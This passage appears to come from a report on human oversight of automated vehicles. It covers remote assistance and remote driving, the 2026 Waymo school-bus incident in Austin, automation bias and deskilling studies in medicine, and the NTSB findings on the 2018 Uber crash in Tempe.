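A fixed set of rules, which the learned model can't override, determines which actions are acceptable. The model only ranks the actions that pass. In simulation, adding this ranking raised the robot's success rate by 7 percentage points over the rules alone and cut the share of collisions that the model failed to predict from 21% to 14%. The model is useful for ranking, but it still misses too many collisions to decide which actions are permitted.

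The ladder assumes that a verified stop is always available, which was not true of the humanoid. It also puts moving again ahead of calling a person, as the Cruise taxi did. Backing up a few centimetres is sensible for a robot arm that has run out of acceptable movements. But after contact with something that may be a person, the system should skip the steps that involve moving and stay still while it calls somebody.

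Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often a robot reaches each step alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is of little use. Stops can also endanger people in ways the collision rate doesn't measure. Suppose two taxi services each have one injury crash per million kilometres, but one makes a fallback stop every 10,000 kilometres and the other every 100. Over a million kilometres, the first stops 100 times and the second 10,000 times. If one stop in 1,000 delays an ambulance, the second service causes ten such delays every million kilometres, while the first causes one every ten million.

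The number of fallback stops also helps to interpret a change in the crash rate. If crashes fall after a software update but fallback stops triple, the software may be stopping more readily rather than driving better. Remote staff will also have three times as many stops to handle.

### Losing the radio link

When the connection to a remotely driven vehicle fails, the person who would deal with an emergency can no longer control the vehicle. Better networks make such failures rarer, but a company that depends on public phone masts can't rule them out.

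One proposal is the "free corridor", the path that the car would follow if the link broke. The screen shows this path to the remote driver, who keeps it clear. Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out a trade-off in the corridor's length. A long corridor forces the driver to go slowly and may be impossible to keep clear among parked cars, while a short one requires hard braking, which endangers whoever is behind. The corridor also doesn't protect a pedestrian who steps into it from behind a van after the link breaks.

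Brettin and colleagues (2026) start from a common plan for roadworks, in which an automated car reaches a construction site outside its operating domain and requests a remote driver to take it through. If the link fails halfway, the remote driver can no longer stop the car, and the automated system would have to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre in surroundings it wasn't designed for.

They therefore propose an operating domain for remote operation. Its main rule is that a person may operate the vehicle remotely only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the link, so good network coverage alone is not enough. A separate on-board system, built only to reach that condition, could make this domain larger than the one for automated driving.

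One example is a motorway with an 80 km/h limit. The automated system can drive it in dry weather but not in rain. A remote driver can take over in rain because the vehicle can still stop itself acceptably if the remote link fails. Neither may drive in snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter, when snow is likely.

The proposal is an argument with a worked example, and nobody has yet shown that such a stopping system can be built for difficult places. Brettin and colleagues concede that the system would have to be Level 4, since no driver is left to take over. That weakens the case for remote driving as a cheap substitute for better automation. The British guide BSI Flex 1886 takes a similar position. It calls for enough self-driving capability on board to carry out the manoeuvre when the link fails, and notes that stopping in a straight line is often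 not low-risk.

The rule also applies to remote assistance, although the danger is usually smaller. A car that receives advice still controls itself, so it can stop safely within its operating domain if the link fails. It may not be able to do so if the advice leads it outside that domain. For example, driving through 200 metres of roadworks at 10 km/h takes 72 seconds, and a car that can't stop safely there on its own depends on the link the whole time.

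## Asking a remote person and using the answer

In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of the questions they send to remote staff before an assistant replies. In the remaining cases, the reply comes from someone who saw the scene on a screen a few seconds earlier and may have misread it. How much the car should rely on that reply depends on what the person could see, how the software worded the question and which answers it allowed.

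### What triggers a request and what the person sees

Waymo's cars send requests to remote assistants when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when the software could proceed with confidence. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle, and each goes to an available assistant certified for that type of request. Cars run by Motional, another driverless-taxi company, come to a safe stop, then send a proposed plan that the assistant can approve or replace. At May Mobility, assistants suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

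Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) reports that its assistants see live video from the car's outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software perceives. Rewinding helps with a school bus, because its red lights flash and may be dark in a single frame. Relying on the drawing is riskier. If the software has missed a stop arm (the folding stop sign on the side of a school bus), the drawing will presumably lack it too, and an assistant who looks mainly at the drawing will repeat the mistake.

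The person may also not have been following the vehicle before the question arrives. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) say that an operator assesses the situation only after receiving a notification, confirming it and connecting. One said that remote operation pays only if operators do other work while they wait. The operator then has to work out from the pictures what a driver at the scene would have seen happen, such as the bus pulling up.

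### Questions and permitted answers

In one of Waymo's examples, a car encounters a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones and asks a remote assistant which lane they are meant to close. Assistants can influence the car's route by marking a lane as closed, requesting a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposing a path for the car to consider.

Researchers are still comparing ways to give such guidance. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance at roadworks with 23 participants, who handled up to four requests at once. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents a touchscreen for sending high-level commands and reports how 14 experienced remote operators evaluated it. Studies this small can reveal a confusing screen, but they probably can't establish whether people answer wrongly 1%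 or 3% of the time, a difference that greatly affects how useful a reply is.

### Advice and control

A remote driver has more to do than a remote assistant who only gives advice. According to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, the remote driver assesses the situation, sends driving commands, watches the vehicle carry them out, guides it back to a safe state and asks the automation to resume. Control passes from the automation to the driver and back, and the driver needs current images throughout.

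Waymo stated in a February 2026 letter that its service does not rely on remote drivers, but the letter describes one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff could prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote operation, including whether the work met the definition of remote assistance, and confirmed that the operation followed the industry's best-practice guide.

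Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, the system checks the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle before it accepts commands. One passage of the letter permits a person to take over at up to 2 mph, but another permits it only from a standstill. Staff can also send single commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, which fall between advice and driving.

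### Collisions during remote driving

Tesla has reported five collisions to the US regulator NHTSA in which a remote person was driving. The table is based on UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises a count by the news site Electrek.

| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
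| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | about 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | about 1 mph |

In the first two cases, a safety monitor was behind the wheel and the car had no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston car had stopped on a dead-end street, and the remote driver steered it onto a grassy slope. Walford (2026) writes in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that this was the first report in which Tesla listed the driver as remote on the regulator's form.

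A car at 10 mph covers 4.5 metres per second. If pictures and commands each take 0.15 seconds to travel and the remote driver needs a second to react, the car moves almost 6 metres before it starts to brake. This delay might have contributed to the faster collisions. It hardly explains the one in Dallas, since at 0.4 mph the car would have moved less than 25 centimetres in the same time. The car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the driver more likely misjudged the gap on the screen.

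Electrek (2026) points out that nobody outside Tesla can calculate a collision rate, because the company doesn't disclose how often its staff take over. The commentator Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts these five among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025 and finds no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. But Waymo and Zoox don't drive their cars remotely, so the absence of remote drivers from their reports doesn't show how often wrong advice contributes to a crash. Remote drivers also get the situations that the software couldn't handle, so even a high collision rate wouldn't show that sending somebody to the car would have been safer overall.

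### How old the picture is

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven companies how long information takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote person, and published its findings on 31 March. A dash means the findings include no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
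| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has identified a corresponding limit for remote assistance. It still argues that every millisecond may count when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. That argument applies much better to driving a car remotely than to giving it advice. Waymo says its requests for remote assistance aren't meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

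If the assistant takes 8 seconds to reply, as assumed in the previous section, a delay of 250 milliseconds each way makes the picture 8.5 seconds old when the answer reaches the car. Moving the assistant from the Philippines to Michigan would reduce that to 8.3 seconds. Waymo and the senator also disagree about whether physical distance matters. Waymo notes that its American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart, while the senator's office notes that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer. Both are right, but for advice the difference is small compared with the time the assistant takes to reply.

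A company can also limit how long an answer remains valid. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and Waymo's cars keep checking a suggestion against what their sensors detect. The time limit should start when the camera takes the picture, because a person can give a prompt answer about an old image.

According to Waymo's letter, an alert is meant to reach staff about 100 milliseconds after a collision so that they can confirm it, but the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. This looks questionable after the Cruise crash, in which a taxi dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over without confirmation. Waymo may well have an exception for a person under the car, but the letter doesn't mention one.

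### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer, and the car acted on it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the incident in a preliminary account. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

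1. At about 7:55 in the morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car, heading east in the inner lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
4. The stopped Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
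5. Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road.
6. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus illegally, but no crash occurred. The street had no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo car's lanes. In these conditions, a person could reasonably be expected to do better than the software.

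The NTSB has established the question, the reply and the order of events, although it calls this information preliminary and subject to change. It is still investigating all aspects of the incident, including the probable cause. Its account doesn't include why the assistant answered "No", which images they saw, how old those images were, what the software itself had estimated or how it weighed the reply. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives no reason for it. The investigation began in January and was expected to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

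Senator Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without American licences work in the Philippines, though location alone doesn't prove which licence the assistant held. The car had already stopped for the bus before it sent the question, and the bus's arms were still out when the car drove on, so even a picture half a second old should have shown them. A frozen picture, the wrong camera view or a misreading would all fit the published facts.

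The wording may also have contributed, although the NTSB has not said so. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and an assistant could answer "No" because the vehicle didn't look like a school bus or the lights looked dark. The wording also leaves out that the car may drive on after a "No". It would be safer to ask only whether any red light is flashing or any stop arm is out, and to state what the car will do after each answer.

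The incident came a month after Waymo announced a recall to stop its cars from passing school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports.

### Weighing a reply with Bayes' rule

A reply is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let *p* be the software's estimate, before it asks, that the signals are active. Let *m* be the share of active signals for which the person answers "No", and *f* the share of inactive signals for which the person answers "Yes". After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

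$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{“No”}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and the remote person answers wrongly 2% of the time whether or not they are active. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 900, and the person wrongly answers "No" in 18 of those. The signals are inactive in the other 100, and the person correctly answers "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers are wrong, which means that after a "No" there is still about a 15.5% chance that the signals are active.

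The person is right 98% of the time, yet nearly one in six of these "No" replies is wrong, because inactive signals were rare to begin with. The same reply means something quite different when the software starts from another estimate:

| Software's estimate before asking | After "No" | After "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 84% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 99.8% |
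| 99% | 67% | 99.98% |

With the costs in the earlier school-bus example, the car should pass only if the chance that the bus's signal is active is below about 0.1%. One "No" from the remote person is enough for the car to pass if the software's estimate was below about 4.7%. If the estimate was 90%, one "No" would be enough only from a person who missed no more than about one active signal in 9,000.

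The formula needs a calibrated estimate from the software and error rates for the person that hold for that kind of scene. If glare hides the lights from the camera, the software and the person will tend to make the same mistake, so the true chance after a "No" is higher than the formula gives with an average miss rate. The 90% is only an illustration, as nobody has published what Waymo's software estimated in Austin.

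### When a reply should change what the car does

In this example, the car can act on a "Yes" with little other support because the answer adds caution. Even if the software initially put the chance at 1%, a "Yes" raises it to 33%, and a mistaken "Yes" mainly causes a delay. A "No" needs much more support because it removes caution. Similarly, a car can accept "keep clear of that lane" on weaker evidence than "that lane is open", provided that keeping clear is itself safe.

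Where a mistake could kill someone, a second check is worthwhile, but a second person adds less if both people look at the same pictures, as they probably would. If their mistakes were independent, two "No" replies would reduce the 90% to about 0.4%, and a third would bring it below 0.1%. If the second person also misses 30% of the active signals that the first has missed, two "No" replies leave about 5%. A view from another camera may add more than a second person looking at the same view. With a school bus, the car can also wait until the bus drives away.

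A remote person's answer can be correct for the picture they saw but out of date by the time the car moves. Suppose 5% of stopped buses with their lights off turn them on within ten seconds. A correct "No" based on a ten-second-old picture would then leave a 5% chance that the signals are active, fifty times the limit. The car therefore needs to check its cameras again just before it moves. If they still indicate active signals, it should stay stopped and send new pictures.

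The person also needs to be able to answer "I cannot tell". If the only choices are "Yes" and "No", someone looking at an unclear picture has to guess, and the software can't distinguish the guess from a confident answer. Suppose assistants choose "I cannot tell" for 5% of pictures, whether or not the signals are active, and this cuts their wrong answers from 2% to 0.5%. A "No" then lowers the estimated probability that the signals are active from 90% to about 4.5%, instead of 15.5%. An "I cannot tell" leaves the estimate at 90%, and the car remains stopped.

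Remote assistants will answer "I cannot tell" only if it doesn't count against them. Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends their certification after a mistake until they have had further training. Such a system would have to count an honest "I cannot tell" as correct, or assistants would have a reason to guess when a picture is probably fine.

A company could measure its assistants' miss rate for each kind of question by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into training sessions. It would need many scenes with active signals, including some where the lights are hard to see, to find out whether people miss one active signal in 50 or one in 500.

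### Rejecting bad advice

All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox went furthest, writing that its car won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if an assistant's information is out of date. But the software can check advice only against what it perceives, and a car often asks for help because that perception is uncertain.

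A car can easily check some of the advice it gets from a remote assistant. If the assistant suggests a route, the car can use its sensors to see whether the route is clear. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. A factual answer, such as whether a bus's signals are active, is harder to check if the car asked because it couldn't tell.

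This protection failed in Austin. The software's own estimate may already have been low, so the reply matched its mistake and there was no conflict to detect. Or the estimate may have been high and the reply overrode it. The published facts are consistent with either explanation. Waymo would need better perception of school-bus signals in the first case and a different rule for weighing replies in the second.

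The assurance may still hold for collisions, since the car might well have braked if a child had stepped out in front of it. But passing the bus would be unsafe even so, because a child can run out from behind the bus too late for any car to stop. This is why drivers have to wait even when they see no child.

One incident can't show how often such checks fail, and the companies' software may reject bad advice every day without anyone hearing of it. The companies could test the checks directly by giving the software wrong answers in simulation and counting how many it acts on. Waymo says it tests every software release's ability to refuse unsafe path suggestions. The Austin case suggests that factual answers need the same test, especially those that allow a stopped car to move.

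The distinction between advice and control also gave less protection in this incident than it appears to. The software did all the steering and braking, but it drove on after a one-word reply. The remote assistant may have had as much influence over the decision to drive on as a remote driver would have had, with less information about the consequences.

### Qualifications and undisclosed numbers

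The senator's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share lacked an American driving licence. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They need a local licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate. Its emergency team works only in the United States.

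How much a local licence matters probably depends on the question. Anyone with good eyesight can report whether a stop arm is out, but deciding whether a car must stop for it requires knowledge of the local law. Companies can reduce the need for that knowledge by asking about visible facts and leaving the rules to the software. A California law on where remote drivers may work and how they must be licensed takes effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

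May Mobility defended the companies' refusal to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, arguing that the figures change quickly, follow no common standard and could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material", because its cars resolve most of them unaided. This is a fair objection to counting requests. The senator had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would largely avoid the problem, but Waymo withheld that figure too, as a trade secret.

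Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has a less charitable explanation. Futurism quotes her as saying that publishing the figures would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are". The companies' silence fits her view, but it would also fit a wish to keep competitors from tracking their progress. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the senator has asked federal safety officials to investigate.

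Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026. The company attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. Without the total number of interactions, nobody can tell whether its cars now need less help or mostly need help with other things.

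## Relying on people to watch continuously and take over

A car can request help only when its software detects that an output is uncertain. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong output, it sends no request, and a person has to notice the mistake unprompted. Some operating organisations therefore employ supervisors, and companies testing driverless cars often put one in the driver's seat. There are good reasons to think this job is harder than driving, even though there is usually nothing to do.

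### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of those reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants whose operators had stopped controlling the process by hand and now monitored automatic controls. Designers who consider people unreliable automate what they can, then leave those same people the tasks nobody could work out how to automate.

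Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner. By the time an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the situation calls for more skill than normal.

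Taking over also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once has very little information to act on.

Checking the automation is also difficult. If a computer does the job because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the person can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

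Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and industrial practice, not from an experiment. Some plant operators had several minutes to work out what was happening, which is more time than a driver has. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge accepts only a reliable automatic response. She writes that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

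### Attention during a long watch

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, writes that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

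The rarity of failures makes this worse. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews research on "automation complacency", which means paying too little attention to a system because it usually works. People detect a smaller share of failures when a system seldom fails, so supervision tends to get worse as automation improves. If new software fails half as often but the supervisor misses three times the share of failures, more failures go undetected than before.

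Suppose a car needs an emergency intervention once in 1,000 hours. A supervisor who watches for four hours a day, 200 days a year, will see fewer than one a year on average. Nothing happens on the other shifts, so the supervisor learns to expect nothing.

### Time to take over

The Tempe car's records include one ordinary takeover, about 19 minutes before the crash. The supervisor took control 3 seconds after an audible alert signalled that the automation was disengaging. A car at 44 mph covers 59 metres in that time. This is one response by one person, and nothing suggests that it was urgent. She was also responding to a sound, whereas a supervisor without an alert first has to notice the problem.

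Taking control doesn't guarantee good driving afterwards. According to Bainbridge, people who have just taken over have to wait to see the effect of each action, and may not know whether the system or their own correction caused a bad result. In an earlier incident involving the same company's test cars, the person in the driver's seat took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle, steered away and hit a parked car. Someone who had been driving all along might have done the same, so the incident shows only that a prompt takeover can still end in a collision.

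The company told its supervisors to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. This shortens the movement needed to take over, but it does much less to help them notice a hazard.

### Accepting a wrong output

Even an attentive supervisor is susceptible to automation bias. The clearest measurements come from medical imaging, because researchers can control what advice the person reading a scan sees.

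*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

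| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. Sánchez also notes that real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists follow wrong suggestions, but it can't be used to predict how often they will do so in a screening programme.

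The more worrying case for a supervisor is a machine that fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people search less well when the machine has flagged nothing. It is the closest medical parallel to a car that fails to react to something in the road.

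Experience may protect people in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. But each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, and wrong suggestions clearly affected very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

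Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

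### Skill after exposure to AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to Bainbridge's claim about fading skill. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI that marks possible growths in the bowel. It counted only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after.

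The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. There was still a fall after statistical adjustment.

Nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random. Sánchez lists trends over time, seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the decline. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, for example, examinations without it would have found fewer even with no loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

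A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
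| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help a supervisor, who works with the automation every day and has to take over during that work.

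The Norwegian result is also consistent with a real loss. The experienced doctors' confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish doctors' fall. They may also have relied on the AI less than the Polish doctors did, because it never improved their detection.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, and one supervisor sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the supervisor.

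| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | The supervisor looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her "vehicle" |
| 5.2 | The label changes to "other", meaning an unknown object, and the software assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 | The label changes back to "vehicle" |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
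| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "other", and the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | The label changes to "bicycle", the software predicts a collision, and a 1-second block on braking begins |
| About 1 | The supervisor looks up |
| 0.2 | The block ends, an alert sounds, and the software starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The supervisor starts to steer |

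The sensors detected the woman early enough. The software predicted her path from her label and her earlier positions, but it discarded those positions every time the label changed, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its supervisors to expect people to cross this way, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

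The changing labels were evidence of uncertainty. A system designed to account for it could have slowed down when the label kept switching, whatever the object was. Uber's system instead acted on each new label as if it were certain, and it gave the supervisor no sign that the labels were changing.

Uber had added the 1-second block because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The block applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the supervisor was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert her. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the crash, the car would only slow gently, even though braking harder would have softened the impact.

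Removing the block would probably not have been enough. By a rough calculation, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to the low or mid 30s. The software needed to respond to the uncertainty in its outputs several seconds earlier.

An attentive supervisor could probably have prevented the crash. When the car came out of a curve, it was 74 metres from the point of impact. At nearly 45 mph, it needed about 22 metres to stop under the hardest braking the road allowed, which left roughly 2.6 seconds to see the woman and start braking. The NTSB estimated 2 to 4 seconds. But a television programme was streaming on the supervisor's phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

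The Volvo's factory emergency braking was also off, because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber's engineers could limit the automatic braking because they were counting on an alert operator. The NTSB attributes the operator's long distraction to complacency, a typical effect of automation that usually works. The automatic braking and the operator were therefore not independent safeguards, and a calculation that assumed they were would have overstated the car's safety.

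### What Uber knew about its supervisors

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining supervisor more work and left no one else in the car to help watch the road.

Uber had cameras facing its supervisors, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, of whom Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Finding that many violations in so few checks should have prompted the company to check everyone. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this supervisor's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her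 performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety management but had no experience in it.

### Keeping supervisors attentive

After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a manager when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Such a system would very likely have caught the Tempe supervisor long before the crash, because on an earlier loop she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB says the changes begin to address the oversight failures, but gives no measurement of their effect. A camera also can't detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it.

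Uber, which had previously allowed 10 hours of driving, also limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a compulsory break after 2. Two hours is still four times Mackworth's half hour, and the Tempe supervisor had been driving for only about 45 minutes and showed no sign of fatigue. Shorter shifts are a sensible way to reduce tiredness, but boredom sets in sooner. Two people in a car could swap roles every half hour, which would fit the vigilance research better.

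Alerting people sooner seems more promising. Uber's system already had a graded alert for the edge of its mapped area, with a first sound in advance, then a second sound and a gradual slowdown if nobody took over. It had nothing similar for objects it couldn't identify. In Volvo's simulation, the factory-fitted warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving about 1.4 seconds to start braking, less than half the time the supervisor had taken to respond to the earlier alert.

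A warning that gives the supervisor enough time to respond has to come while the evidence is still weak, so more of the warnings will be false. It therefore makes sense for the car to slow down a little at the first sign of doubt, which also gives the supervisor more time, and to sound the loud alarm only when a hazard looks likely. Bainbridge recommends alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, but warns that a mass of flashing red lights will confuse them.

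### Displaying uncertainty

The car could also show the supervisor which of its outputs are uncertain, for example by highlighting an object whose label keeps changing. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from standards, regulations and research. Examples include a decision aid that alerts the person when there is too little data for a recommendation, and a system that detects an operator's fatigue and adjusts its operation. Sánchez likewise favours explicit uncertainty estimates over explanations that software generates after producing an answer. Neither work measures whether such displays help a supervisor catch more errors.

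A displayed number can mislead too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the trainee had categorised the image correctly, the trainee changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A poorly calibrated display could similarly lead a supervisor to relax at the wrong moment. In a car, reading a screen also takes the supervisor's eyes off the road, so a sound or a mark in the line of sight is probably better than a constantly changing percentage.

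### Test cases and manual practice

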